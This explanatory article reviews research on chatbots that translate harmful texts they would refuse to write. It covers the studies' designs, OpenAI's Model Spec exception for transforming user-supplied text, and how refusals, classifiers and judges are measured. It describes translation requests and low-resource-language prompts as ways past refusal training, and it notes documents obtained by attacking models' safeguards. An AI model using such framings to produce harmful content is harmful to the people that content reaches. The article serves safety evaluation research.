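# Language models that translate harmful text they would refuse to write

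## What a translation request is and how models learn to refuse

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, will usually refuse to explain how to build a weapon. But if the same user pastes in an English document that explains how to build it and asks for a Chinese translation, many models will write one. The translation contains the kind of instructions the model refused to give, and people who read Chinese but not English can now use them.

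Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, illustrate the problem with a similar case and then test how common it is. They gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts on hatred, harassment, self-harm, sex and violence, and asked them to translate each into traditional Chinese. On average across the models, an automatic filter judged the output harmful for a little more than half of the requests. The rate varied widely between models, and none of the ten categories of text covered weapon instructions, so the average is only a rough guide to the case above.

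### The parts of a translation request

In a direct request, the user asks the model to write harmful content itself, whereas in a translation request, the user supplies a text in one language (the source language) and asks the model to put it into another (the target language). *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of how models handle harmful documents, used English as the source and Chinese as the target.

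A translation request has two layers, an instruction and the text to be translated, and chatbot makers want their models to keep the two apart. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) instructs them to treat quoted text as information, not orders, unless instructions outside the quotation give it authority. A plain translation request gives it none, so the model should translate any commands or questions in the text without obeying or answering them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to know how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German. The right response is the German translation, which doesn't tell anyone where to buy cannabis, and OpenAI marks a refusal as wrong.

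A dedicated translation engine, such as Google Translate or DeepL, is built only to translate. Its user enters a text and picks two languages. Users can give a general chatbot any instruction, and its makers have trained it to refuse some.

### How training produces refusal

Developers teach a language model to write before they teach it to refuse. In pre-training, they give a neural network a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have it predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts it to lower −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. After many such adjustments, the network writes fluently. It has usually learned to translate to some extent, because the text includes many languages, and it has also learned a fair amount about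 poisons and explosives. At this stage, the model does not reliably refuse harmful requests, or even answer questions. Given a question, it may write three more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers collect written instructions, each with a good response, and continue training the model on those pairs until it does what people ask. Fu and colleagues name two well-known collections, T0 and FLAN, which recast standard language-processing tasks as plain instructions. They took the prompts for their own tests, including translation, from FLAN's templates. A translation example in such a collection pairs a text with its translation, so these examples always train the model to translate.

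Developers train the model to refuse only after this, most often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer A a score r(A). The probability that a person prefers A to B is usually modeled as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), which is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. When a prompt asks how to make a bomb, people prefer the answer that declines, so the reward model scores it higher and the language model learns to give it. Chu and colleagues list other methods used alongside this one, including reward models that apply written rules and "red teaming", in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model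 so that its developers can train against it.

This leaves the model with a tendency to refuse requests that resemble its training examples, not a list of forbidden topics to look up. The choice of examples therefore matters, and according to Fu and colleagues, they have mostly been open questions with no document attached. Chu and colleagues read 500 samples from hh-rlhf, which they describe as the largest public collection of such preference data, and found none that resembled translation. That is a small sample, and companies do not publish the data behind their current models, which may well include more translation examples. Both groups suspect that this imbalance is one reason models translate harmful text they would refuse to write.

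Many companies screen a chatbot's input or output for harmful content with a separate model called a safeguard classifier. The classifier can block a translation that the chatbot would produce, so users may not see what the chatbot would do on its own.

### Refusing the task and refusing the content

A model can refuse because the instruction is harmful (task-level refusal) or because the supplied text is harmful (content-level refusal). Chu and colleagues identify harmful tasks by setting aside whatever the user has supplied and checking whether the remaining instruction would still break an AI company's usage policies, as "Explain how to build a bomb" would. They say only that a task like "Translate this document", which passes this test, "seems" harmless, since nobody can tell what it will lead to without the document.

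By this test every translation request is harmless as a task, and a model that judged only the task would translate anything. Some models also refuse because of the text they are asked to translate. Fu and colleagues collected 6,985 harmful documents and gave them to Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, with a plain instruction to translate the article from English to Chinese. The smaller of the two versions they tested complied with about 8 per cent of the requests. Since the instruction gave no reason to refuse, the documents must have caused the refusals. The result probably overstates somewhat how reliably Llama 2 refuses to translate harmful text. The documents were answers that the researchers had obtained from Llama 2 and one other model by attacking their safeguards, so they were close to the material that Meta had trained Llama 2 to avoid.

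Content-level refusal requires more of a model than refusing a harmful question, which it only has to recognise. To refuse a harmful translation, the model has to read a text that may run to several pages, judge it as a whole, and let that judgement override an instruction it has learned to follow.

### Asking in another language

People often confuse translation requests with a better-known weakness of chatbots, which is that some models refuse a harmful question in English but answer it in another language, particularly a low-resource language (one with little text available for training). Chu and colleagues count asking in another language among the methods for getting a model to "complete an explicitly harmful task", and they distinguish it from their own subject.

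A user who asks a harmful question in another language is still making a direct request, and the model's answer comes from its own training. A user who asks for a translation supplies the harmful content. When a model answers the harmful question, it does so because the refusals it has learned have not carried over to the new language. A model may refuse harmful questions in both languages and still translate harmful text, because a translation request doesn't ask a harmful question. Extra safety training in more languages should help models refuse harmful questions in those languages, but there is little reason to expect it to help much with translation requests.

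OpenAI's rules of October 2025 treat answering in another language differently from translating. The model must not write forbidden content even in disguised form, and OpenAI gives "in another language" as an example of disguise, alongside text in cipher or written backwards. But when the user supplies the text and asks for a translation, OpenAI tells the model to comply.

The two can still occur in a single request, for instance when a user asks for a harmful text to be translated into a low-resource language. The response then depends on both how well the model understands the text and how it tends to behave in that language.

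### Two readings of the gap

A model that refuses to write a text and then translates it may have failed to detect that the text is harmful. It may instead be following a reasonable rule, because the user already has the text and the model adds nothing to it.

Chu and colleagues take the first view. They compare the model with a human translator and cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters. By their account, the code obliges members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on weapon production. They also cite Tarek Mehanna's conviction for providing material support to al-Qaeda, which rested in part on his translations of extremist books and videos into English. The comparison has some value as a description of what people expect from a conscientious translator, but less as a standard for software, because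 the code binds professionals who can question a client, and Mehanna's crime was support for a terrorist organisation, with translation as one form of it.

Their more direct evidence comes from an experiment on 94 hateful texts. When they told six models to run a safety check before translating, harmful translations fell sharply. They concluded that the models had been "unwitting accomplices" that could recognise the harm but did not check for it. That may be right, but the instruction also signals that the user wants caution, so a model that had recognised the harm all along and was following a permissive rule might respond in the same way.

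OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells the model to comply with "limited requests" to translate, paraphrase, summarise or otherwise transform text the user has supplied, even when the output would ordinarily be prohibited. OpenAI reasons that once a user has the text, "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal". It adds that many simpler tools can translate, and that people have legitimate reasons to process this material, such as content moderation.

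The exception applies only if the user includes the text itself, so a title or a web link does not count. The model may not fill in missing steps, or clarify or correct instructions meant for a harmful purpose. That last limit is harder to follow in translation than in spell-checking, because a translator has to decide what a garbled sentence means. The exception does not cover sexual content involving minors, which the model must never produce in any form. OpenAI's other policies still apply, including one that tells the model to refuse a user who reveals an illicit purpose. The model should therefore refuse a user who explains that the translation is for an accomplice, even if it would have translated the same text without the explanation.

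The rule was not new in 2025. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, summarised an earlier version that already allowed models to transform hazardous information a user had supplied. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a reorganised Spec built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi judged the two texts similar in philosophy and practice, but this judgement was about the whole document rather than the translation rule. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

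So the same behaviour can count as a failure or a success, depending on the standard. Chu and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 dated 11 December 2025, about six weeks after the October 2025 rules appeared. They recorded a harmful response when the model translated a hateful or violent text, although OpenAI's rules would have called for much the same output. Their standard of harm also came from OpenAI, but from its usage policies, which govern what customers may do with a model.

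Why a model translates harmful text is a separate question from whether it should. A model might simply fail to notice the harm and so do by accident what a sensible rule would have required. Its behavior at the edges of the rule is evidence of why it translates. A model that follows something like OpenAI's exception should be able to say that a text is harmful and still translate it, but should stop when the user announces a criminal purpose. A model that has failed to notice the harm would probably continue, unless the announcement itself made it cautious.

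Whether a model should translate a harmful text depends largely on what it means for the user to have the text already. OpenAI's premise looks sound in one respect. Chu and colleagues worried that a model might elaborate on harmful material from its own knowledge, so they scored how closely each harmful response kept to the supplied text, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translations averaged 4.94, which suggests that the models added very little. But a person can have a document and be unable to read it, and for that person the translation supplies nearly everything. A translation can also reach new readers. Chu and colleagues give the example of an English text on ways to bully someone, which, once translated into French, can do harm in French-speaking communities that the original would not have reached. OpenAI's reasoning addresses the user who can't read the original by pointing to other tools,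 so a central question is how much a chatbot's translation adds over Google Translate's. The reasoning deals much less with harm to people who never made a request.

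## How the gap between refusing and translating is measured

To measure the gap, researchers have to ask the same model both to write and to translate the same harmful content, then compare how often it complies. The translation rate alone is not enough, because a model that translates 60 per cent of a set of harmful texts might also write 60 per cent of them on request, which would mean it is permissive about both.

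### The matched design

The researchers start with a list of harmful questions and obtain a written answer to each. The model then gets two requests per item, in separate conversations. The direct request is the question alone. The translation request is the written answer, with an instruction to translate it into the target language. Suppose there are n items, and the model produces the content for D of them on direct request and translates T of them. Then

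compliance gap = T/n − D/n

and researchers usually state it in percentage points.

Every item appears in both halves of the test, so researchers can also calculate the gap item by item. Let b be the number of items the model translates but would not write, and c the number it writes but would not translate. The gap is (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of items. Items with the same outcome in both halves don't affect b − c. Publishing b and c as well as the gap helps distinguish models. A model with b = 60 and c = 5 has the same gap as one with b = 55 and c = 0, but it also refuses to translate five texts that it would write itself.

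The direct requests and the translation requests should differ only in the task. If the direct answers are in English and the translations are in Swahili, the comparison mixes a change of task with a change of language, so it is better to ask for the direct answers in Swahili too. Results can also depend on whether the requests share a conversation. Fu and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Pro 100 harmful documents to translate. It translated 39 when each document came in a new conversation, but only 4 when they all came in one conversation, perhaps because its early refusals made later ones more likely.

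Matching reduces the number of usable items, because an item counts only if it works in every version. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, used the same kind of pairing to study harmful requests written in a mixture of languages, rather than translation requests. They sampled 300 requests and could analyse 190. None of the 45 copyright requests passed their checks, and only 3 of the 20 on chemical and biological harm did, so the study provides very little evidence about chemical and biological requests.

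Neither of the two main studies of harmful translation tested how often models comply when asked for the same content directly. Fu and colleagues got their documents by attacking models that had refused the underlying questions, so they had reason to expect a low rate of direct compliance, at least for Llama 2. Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model write harmful questions and answer them, but did not put the questions to the nine models they tested. Their translation rates are therefore upper limits on the compliance gap. The limit is probably close to the true gap for a cautious model, but could be far too high for a permissive one.

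The number of texts can also make a study look more precise than it is. Chu and colleagues' 1,357 texts came from at most 500 questions, with up to five answers to each, and Fu and colleagues' 6,985 documents came from about 500 queries. If a model refuses to translate one answer to a question, it will probably refuse the others, so five answers to one question give less information than answers to five different questions would. Fu and colleagues dealt with this by also testing 1,000 of their documents, chosen to cover a variety of topics.

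### Four metrics and what they miss

The task process rate is the share of requests for which the model does the task instead of refusing. Fu and colleagues measured it with a list of English phrases such as "I apologize" and "I cannot". They counted an output as a refusal if it contained any of these phrases and as a completed task otherwise. This method takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it doesn't check what else the output contains. One Chinese translation in their paper turns "guilt or shame" into words for shyness and conceit and leaves several phrases in English, but it counts as a completed task, just as a fluent translation would.

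The harmful response rate is h/t, where t is the number of texts supplied for a task and h is the number for which the output is harmful. Chu and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation classifier to decide which outputs were harmful. The rate is closer to what a reader of the output would receive, but it doesn't separate refusals from other harmless outputs, such as bad translations. It also depends on the classifier, which agreed with human annotators 81 per cent of the time on a sample of 600 responses from all nine tasks in the study.

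Chu and colleagues also counted harmful responses per text. They used each text in nine tasks, including translation, summary and story writing, so a text could score from 0 to 9. The score helps to identify the texts that get past a model most often, but a score of 1 does not show which task produced the harmful response. The average score over all texts is the sum of the harmful response rates for the nine tasks, so it adds no new information but is a useful check on the arithmetic. For Llama 3, the reported average of 0.178 harmful responses per text implies an average rate of about 2 per cent per task, but the reported average rate is 4.3 per cent. There is a smaller mismatch for Llama 2, and the figures for the other seven models agree to within about 3 per cent. Llama 3 has the lowest harmful response rate of the nine models on either figure.

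A small language model assigned the groundedness score, which rates from 1 to 5 how closely a harmful response keeps to the supplied text. A high score is no evidence that a translation is complete, since a translation of half a document may contain nothing that was not in the original. In Chu and colleagues' tests, summaries averaged 4.96, slightly more than translations, even though a summary leaves out most of the text.

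### One experiment, several headline rates

In an invented example, a researcher tests a model on 100 harmful items. The model answers 5 of the direct requests and translates 60 of the texts, so the compliance gap is 55 points. A bilingual reader finds that 12 of the translations drop or soften the key content, which leaves 48 faithful ones. A classifier flags only 35 of the translations, all of them faithful. For simplicity, the 5 direct answers are all harmful, and the classifier flags all of them.

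| Measure | Direct requests | Translation requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses other than refusals | 5 | 60 | 55 points |
| Harmful content given faithfully | 5 | 48 | 43 points |
| Responses flagged by the classifier | 5 | 35 | 30 points |

The researcher could truthfully report that the model "complied with" 60 per cent of the translation requests, or that a standard classifier labelled its output "harmful" for 35 per cent of the requests. Readers who saw only one figure would form quite different ideas of the model depending on which it was.

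The right figure is 60 for how often the model refuses harmful text and 48 for how often a requester gets a usable translation. The figure of 35 is a poor estimate of the 48 here, because the classifier catches only 35 of the 48 faithful translations, or about 73 per cent. If the researcher knew that percentage from a separate test, and knew that the classifier never flagged a harmless output, they could recover the 48 by dividing 35 by 0.73.

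The 12 weakened translations are hard to interpret. The model may have softened them because the content was harmful, which would be a kind of partial refusal, or it may just be bad at the language. A useful check is to have it translate harmless texts of similar difficulty and see how often it drops content.

Chance adds further uncertainty. If the model translated all 5 of the items it answered directly, b = 55 and c = 0. The usual formula for paired data then gives a 95 per cent interval of about 45 to 65 points. In this example, changing the measure changes the gap by more than that margin of error.

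### Refusals in the target language

A model can refuse in the target language, and a list of English phrases will miss the refusal. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI on a safeguard classifier of the same name, documents such a case. The company had language models translate harmful and harmless English prompts into 46 languages to make training data. One model refused in Swahili, and the English phrase detector let the refusal through as an ordinary translation. In the invented example, if 10 of the 40 refusals were in the target language, an English phrase list would put the task process rate at 70 per cent instead of 60.

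Astroware detects refusals by comparing meanings instead of words. A multilingual model turns each output into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. The filter compares each output with 16 standard refusals in several languages and drops it if any similarity is above 0.72. Refusals in various languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the threshold separates them by a wide margin. The prompts were short, though, with a median translation of 51 tokens. A long document that a model translates for three pages before refusing to continue would be harder to classify.

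The phrase list can also cause translations to be counted as refusals. Fu and colleagues' list includes "Hello!" and "As an" because refusals from some models contain them. This probably did little harm when the output was in Chinese, but in a test of translation into English, a faithful translation of a speech that opened with "Hello!" would count as a refusal.

Some outputs are neither refusals nor translations. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that about 27 per cent of one provider's Yoruba output fell into repetitive loops. These passed the refusal filter, so they would count as successes in a task process rate. Astroware removed them by dropping any output of eight or more words if fewer than 40 per cent of its words were distinct or the same two-word sequence appeared at least four times.

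### Softened and incomplete translations

Models also omit passages without mentioning it. In one of Chu and colleagues' experiments, the supplied text had one harmful passage among several harmless ones. Two of the weaker models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, had lower harmful response rates when the passage was in certain positions. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models had skipped the passage and translated the rest instead of refusing. The harmful response rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

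Responses that begin as refusals pose the opposite problem. Chu and colleagues found responses in which a model apologised, said it could not translate the original, and offered a more polite version that was still harmful. A phrase list would record these as refusals even though the requester received harmful text.

Astroware used a second language model to compare its translations of harmful prompts with the originals. This verifier rejected translations that weakened the request, removed harmful content or reduced the prompt to a summary, but it worked badly for languages it did not know well. In a pilot with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review had found to be accurate. A study that relied on it would have put the share of faithful translations at about 3 per cent, when nearly all of them were faithful. Although the pilot was small and covered only one language,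 the error was large enough for Astroware to turn off verification for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

Tools for checking a translation tend to fail in the languages where the translation is most doubtful. In these languages there is no good substitute for a person who reads both the source and target languages, and studies without one should probably report only how often the model refused.

### Classifiers and judges

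Classifiers that work well in English often miss harm in other languages. In Astroware's preliminary tests, the rate of missed harm on translated prompts was "well above the English rate", though *HaloGuard 1.0* gives no figure. Classifiers can also flag harmless text. An early version of the classifier was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, and it learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

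This matters for Chu and colleagues' results, because their translations were in traditional Chinese and their figure for the classifier's agreement with human annotators combines all nine tasks. They collected only English texts that the same classifier had flagged, so they could test it on Chinese by checking whether it missed any faithful translations. When they later varied the length and composition of the supplied texts, they found automatic labels too unreliable and had two people label the outputs. They warn that the hand labels may differ from the classifier's, so rates from the two parts of the study are not directly comparable.

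Many researchers now use a general language model as the judge instead. Judges agree well on whether a response is a refusal, but less well on whether it is harmful. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, two judges from different companies labelled 2,376 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.96 for refusal but 0.47 for harmful content. Kappa is defined as κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Changing the judge raised the share of these responses labelled harmful from 6.4 to 17.4 per cent.

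In the main experiment the judges agreed better about harmful content than in the pilot, with a kappa of about 0.88 for each of the two main models. Two people labelled 185 of the responses without seeing the judges' labels. The judges matched the final human label for refusal on 182 and 183 of them, and for harmful content on 178 and 177. They still did slightly worse on harmful content than on refusal, but the difference was much smaller than the pilot suggested.

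Changing the judge affected differences between conditions less than overall rates. In the pilot, it nearly tripled the overall harmful rate, but the measured effect of changing the language of one part of the request fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. A measured compliance gap may be similarly stable, but only if the judge makes similar errors on direct answers and translations. If the direct answers are in English and the translations in Yoruba, the judge will probably miss more harm in the translations, making the measured gap too small. Asking for the direct answers in Yoruba would remove much of this bias.

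### Why two rates can rank the same tasks differently

Fu and colleagues expected models to refuse most often when a task would produce the most harmful output. Instead they found little relation between the two. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. For any task, leaving aside harmful text that comes with a refusal,

harmful response rate = task process rate × share of processed outputs that are harmful

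and the last term depends heavily on what the task asks for. Sentiment analysis asks only whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, so the correct output for a violent threat may be the single word "negative". A translation of the same threat repeats all of it.

Suppose that a model, in another invented case, processes 80 of 100 harmful texts for sentiment analysis and translates 60. Sentiment analysis has the higher task process rate. But if 4 of the sentiment outputs and 48 of the translations are harmful, translation has the higher harmful response rate, at 48% compared with 4%. A developer could use the task process rate to find where the model refuses least and the harmful response rate to find where it produces harmful text most often.

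In Fu and colleagues' tests, too, models processed sentiment analysis requests more often than translation requests, and the sentiment analysis outputs scored as less harmful. Their score has its own weakness. The classifier behind it rates an output together with a prompt, and they gave it the question that had originally produced the harmful document instead of the instruction to translate or classify. It therefore rated each output as an answer to that question, which suits a translation, since it contains the answer, better than a one-word label.

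## Translation compared with other tasks, and older models with newer ones

The two main studies of harmful translation conflict less than they seem to, because they tested mostly different models and measured different things. Fu and colleagues found that models given harmful documents refused to translate them more often than they refused almost any other task. Two years later, Chu and colleagues found that translation led to harmful output more often than any of the other eight tasks they tested.

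### Eight tasks on Llama 2

Fu and colleagues gave their 6,985 documents to the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Each model received every document eight times, once with no instruction and once with each of seven instructions. The instructions were to translate the document into Chinese, summarise it in three sentences, judge its sentiment, pick its topic from a list, answer a question about it, write its next sentence, and restore the capital letters to a lower-case copy. Since the documents stayed the same, differences between the rates come from the instructions.

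| Task | Processed by Llama 2 7B (%) | Processed by Llama 2 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 26.01 | 28.52 |
| Sentiment analysis | 18.87 | 19.73 |
| Restoring capital letters | 16.05 | 21.98 |
| Answering a question | 12.77 | 11.27 |
| Topic classification | 12.68 | 16.55 |
| No instruction | 11.64 | 11.20 |
| Next sentence | 8.69 | 15.65 |
| Translation | 7.67 | 10.45 |

The smaller model summarised more than three times as many documents as it translated. It also refused more often when asked for a translation than when given the document with no instruction. The second comparison is loose, since it is hard to say what "processing" a document means when the user hasn't asked for anything.

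Fu and colleagues repeated the test on four smaller sets of 1,000 documents to check that the result did not depend on their choice of documents. One set covered a wide range of topics, and two held the most and the least toxic documents, as scored by an automatic tool. The fourth came from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers that people have labelled for harm. Across the five sets and two models, the models carried out translation less often than any other task in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was the 13B model on the least toxic documents, which translated 22.3 per cent and answered questions about 20.4 per cent. The 7B model translated 2.3 per cent of the most toxic documents and 19.0 per cent of the least toxic. Averaging over five wordings of each instruction gave a similar pattern on the 7B model.

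There is much less evidence on other models. Fu and colleagues found that three open models of the time, Vicuna, ChatGLM2 and Falcon, did a variety of tasks on harmful documents in almost 100 per cent of cases, and left them out because there were hardly any refusals to compare. They also tried a few examples on GPT-4 by hand, but too few to estimate a refusal rate.

The Gemini Pro results give little support to the claim that models refuse translation most. With a new conversation for each document, the model summarised 42 of 100 documents and translated 39, a difference that could easily be chance. In the main comparison it summarised 28 and translated 4, which looks like a stronger version of the Llama 2 result, but it handled all the documents in one conversation. Earlier exchanges affected Llama 2 as well, and could raise the 7B model's translation rate almost fourfold.

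### Nine tasks on nine models

Chu and colleagues chose their tasks by how much of the output would come from the user's text. Translation, polishing and summary depend almost entirely on that text. When the model extends the text, explains it or writes a story based on it, it combines the user's material with its own knowledge. The remaining three tasks require the model to supply most of the content itself. Two of them ask for posts about an invented ethnic group, written in the style or on the topic of the supplied text, and the third asks for suggestions on how to spread the text's content to the public.

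Each model received all 1,357 texts with all nine tasks, giving 12,213 responses per model and nearly 110,000 in total. The researchers set the models to give almost the same answer every time, and the results barely changed when they repeated a sample of 50 texts three times. They used only one wording for each task, so unlike Fu and colleagues, they could not check whether the wording affected the results.

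The table gives the average harmful response rate over the nine models and the rates for Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Task | Average of nine models (%) | Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 51.2 | 95.6 |
| Summary | 40.0 | 74.0 |
| Explanation | 35.2 | 77.2 |
| Story | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Polishing | 31.9 | 41.6 |
| Extension | 26.8 | 43.3 |
| Suggestions for spreading the content | 14.5 | 20.1 |
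| Posts in the same style | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Posts on the same topic | 7.1 | 0.4 |

The rates fall as the model has to contribute more. The three tasks that depend on the user's text average 41 per cent, the three mixed tasks 32 per cent, and the three that rely on the model's own knowledge 10 per cent.

For translation, Qwen3's harmful response rate was 95.6 per cent, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 79.6 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's 61.4 per cent. Given the overall average, the other six models must have averaged about 37 per cent. Llama 3's rate can't have been above 18 per cent, which it would reach only if all 242 of its harmful responses across the nine tasks were translations.

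In their commentary, Chu and colleagues name GPT-3.5 Turbo as the highest, which conflicts with the Qwen3 figure in their results. The Qwen3 figure is almost certainly right, because the model's nine task rates add up to 3.942, the number of harmful responses per text that the researchers report for it elsewhere. The commentary seems to date from an earlier draft with fewer models, since one caption still refers to "six target LLMs" above a table of nine. The researchers also describe every model except Vicuna as safe on the two post-writing tasks, although Gemini 3 Pro wrote harmful posts in the same style for 41.4 per cent of the texts. The tables are therefore more reliable to quote than the commentary.

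An uncensored language model wrote the supplied texts, so the researchers checked whether human-written ones would have had the same effect. They had a model rewrite 200 harmful posts from the message board 4chan. The rewritten version was still harmful in 184 cases, and they ran both versions of those posts through all nine models. The results were nearly identical. GPT-5.2, for instance, gave 3.27 harmful responses per real post and 3.20 per rewritten one. This suggests that machine-written prose doesn't distort the results much. The comparison is a weaker test of whether the 1,357 supplied texts are a realistic mix, because a model chose their subjects, while the rewritten posts kept the subjects that people had chosen.

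### Why the two rankings differ

Fu and colleagues counted how often a model did the task, while Chu and colleagues counted how often the output was harmful, and the two rates can differ widely. Vicuna processed nearly everything in Fu and colleagues' tests, but a later version had an average harmful response rate of only 43 per cent in Chu and colleagues' tests. The later version might refuse more, but Chu and colleagues read some of its translations and attributed the drops they saw to unstable output, not refusals. Similarly, they say that GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely refused to translate harmful text, yet the classifier flagged no translation for about a fifth of the texts.

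The difference in measure matters especially for summaries, because a summary can leave out the harmful content. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, Gemini Pro was asked to summarise a tutorial on making a firearm and returned three remarks about the law, with none of the instructions. Its summary of a phishing email (a message that tricks people into revealing personal information) described the email as a scam and listed the warning signs. A task process rate counts both responses as completed tasks, although neither would help anyone commit a crime and a classifier would be unlikely to flag them. Gemini refused to translate the same documents, and arguably both the summaries and the refusals were good behaviour.

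Chu and colleagues' method also favours translation because the same classifier had already flagged every supplied text. It should flag a faithful translation too, unless it is less reliable in Chinese. A summary has to reach the classifier's threshold with much less text.

Two results are awkward for this account. Fu and colleagues also scored the harmfulness of outputs, and summaries scored about as high as translations. Their scorer, which rated each output as an answer to the original harmful question, may have overrated summaries that merely mentioned a dangerous subject, but that is a guess. Polishing keeps the whole text, so on this account it should be as harmful as translation. Yet Qwen3's rate for polishing was 41.6 per cent, less than half its rate for translation and well below its rate for summaries. Models may soften harmful language when asked to improve it, or refuse more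 often. Either way, how much of the text a task preserves can't be the whole explanation.

It is possible to work out roughly when a change of measure would reverse the order of translation and summary. The harmful response rate is the task process rate (p) times the share of processed outputs that are harmful (s), so translation comes out above summary when

s(summary) / s(translation) < p(translation) / p(summary)

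In Fu and colleagues' tests, the right-hand side is 0.29 (7.67/26.01) for Llama 2 7B and 0.37 for the 13B version. It is 0.93 for Gemini Pro with a new conversation for each document, and 1 for a model that refuses nothing. If Qwen3 refused very few requests of either kind, its left-hand side is about 0.77 (74.0/95.6). With that ratio, the order would reverse for Gemini Pro and for any model that rarely refuses, but not for Llama 2, where summaries would still lead to harmful output more than twice as often as translations. The 0.77 comes from one model and one set of texts, but it would have to be less than half as large to change the result for Llama 2 7B.

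So the change of measure reverses the ranking only for models that translate nearly as readily as they summarise, and most of Chu and colleagues' results come from permissive models like these. Qwen3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Vicuna, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 produced 83 per cent of the harmful responses in the study. Llama 2 7B, the one model that both groups tested in full, produced 3 per cent, so it could still have refused translations more often than summaries without changing the average much.

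Developers can also change which tasks a model refuses. *Cross-Task Defense*, a 2024 paper on training models to handle harmful documents, reports that suitable instruction tuning made models much safer with such documents, though there was a trade-off with usefulness. Strengthening the tasks most open to misuse was an effective way to improve safety. If a modest amount of extra training can have this effect, the order of tasks in Llama 2 may come from the particular data Meta trained it on rather than from anything general about translation.

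The two groups also used different documents. Those used by Fu and colleagues came from questions about crimes such as tax fraud and bomb-making, while Chu and colleagues used mostly texts that were hateful, sexual, violent or about self-harm. Neither group tested its models on the other's documents, so this difference may explain part of the reversal, but how much is unknown.

### Older and newer models

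Chu and colleagues tested models released between 2023 and 2025. These are their reported harmful response rates, averaged over all nine tasks.

| Model | Developer | Average harmful response rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 44.8 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 43.8 |
| Vicuna | LMSYS | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 38.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 35.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 21.7 |
| Gemma | Google | 11.8 |
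| Llama 2 | Meta | 8.7 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 4.3 |

Only the two Llama figures disagree with the counts of harmful responses per text, and they are probably too high. The counts give 2.0 per cent for Llama 3 and 7.6 per cent for Llama 2. These lower figures also agree better with the averages for each task. The order of the models is the same with either set of figures.

Chu and colleagues conclude only that resistance to harmful text in harmless tasks does not necessarily improve as developers update their models. Their data support this. OpenAI's rate fell by half between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, to 21.7 per cent, then rose to 35.5 with GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 38.9. Rates also moved in both directions between smaller updates. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 44.8 per cent in its June 2023 version, 40.2 in November and 43.5 the following January, and GPT-4 Turbo went from 20.1 to 21.7.

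The stronger claim, that newer models are becoming more willing to process harmful text, doesn't follow. The rate for Meta's models fell from 7.6 per cent with Llama 2 to 2.0 per cent with Llama 3. These two are the closest to a fair comparison across generations, because they come from one company and are nearly the same size (7 and 8 billion parameters). Llama 3 and Gemini 3 Pro differ in developer and size as well as date. Size alone may matter, since in Fu and colleagues' tests the 13B version of Llama 2 processed more documents than the 7B version on six of the eight tasks, although Meta trained both at about the same time.

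Training after the base model is finished seems to matter more than size or age. Chu and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna 1.5 and Llama 2 Chat, which start from the same base model, and Vicuna's harmful response rate was more than five times as high. Vicuna's developers had tuned it mainly on user-shared conversations, while Meta had put a lot of work into teaching Llama 2 to refuse.

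A more capable model can also score worse on this measure without accepting more harmful requests. If an older model garbles a harmful text in translation or skips the worst passage, the classifier may find nothing to flag. A newer model that accepts the same requests but translates well will have a higher harmful response rate. Chu and colleagues saw a related pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where versions with lower harmful response rates ranked lower on a public leaderboard of chatbot quality, but they compared only three versions.

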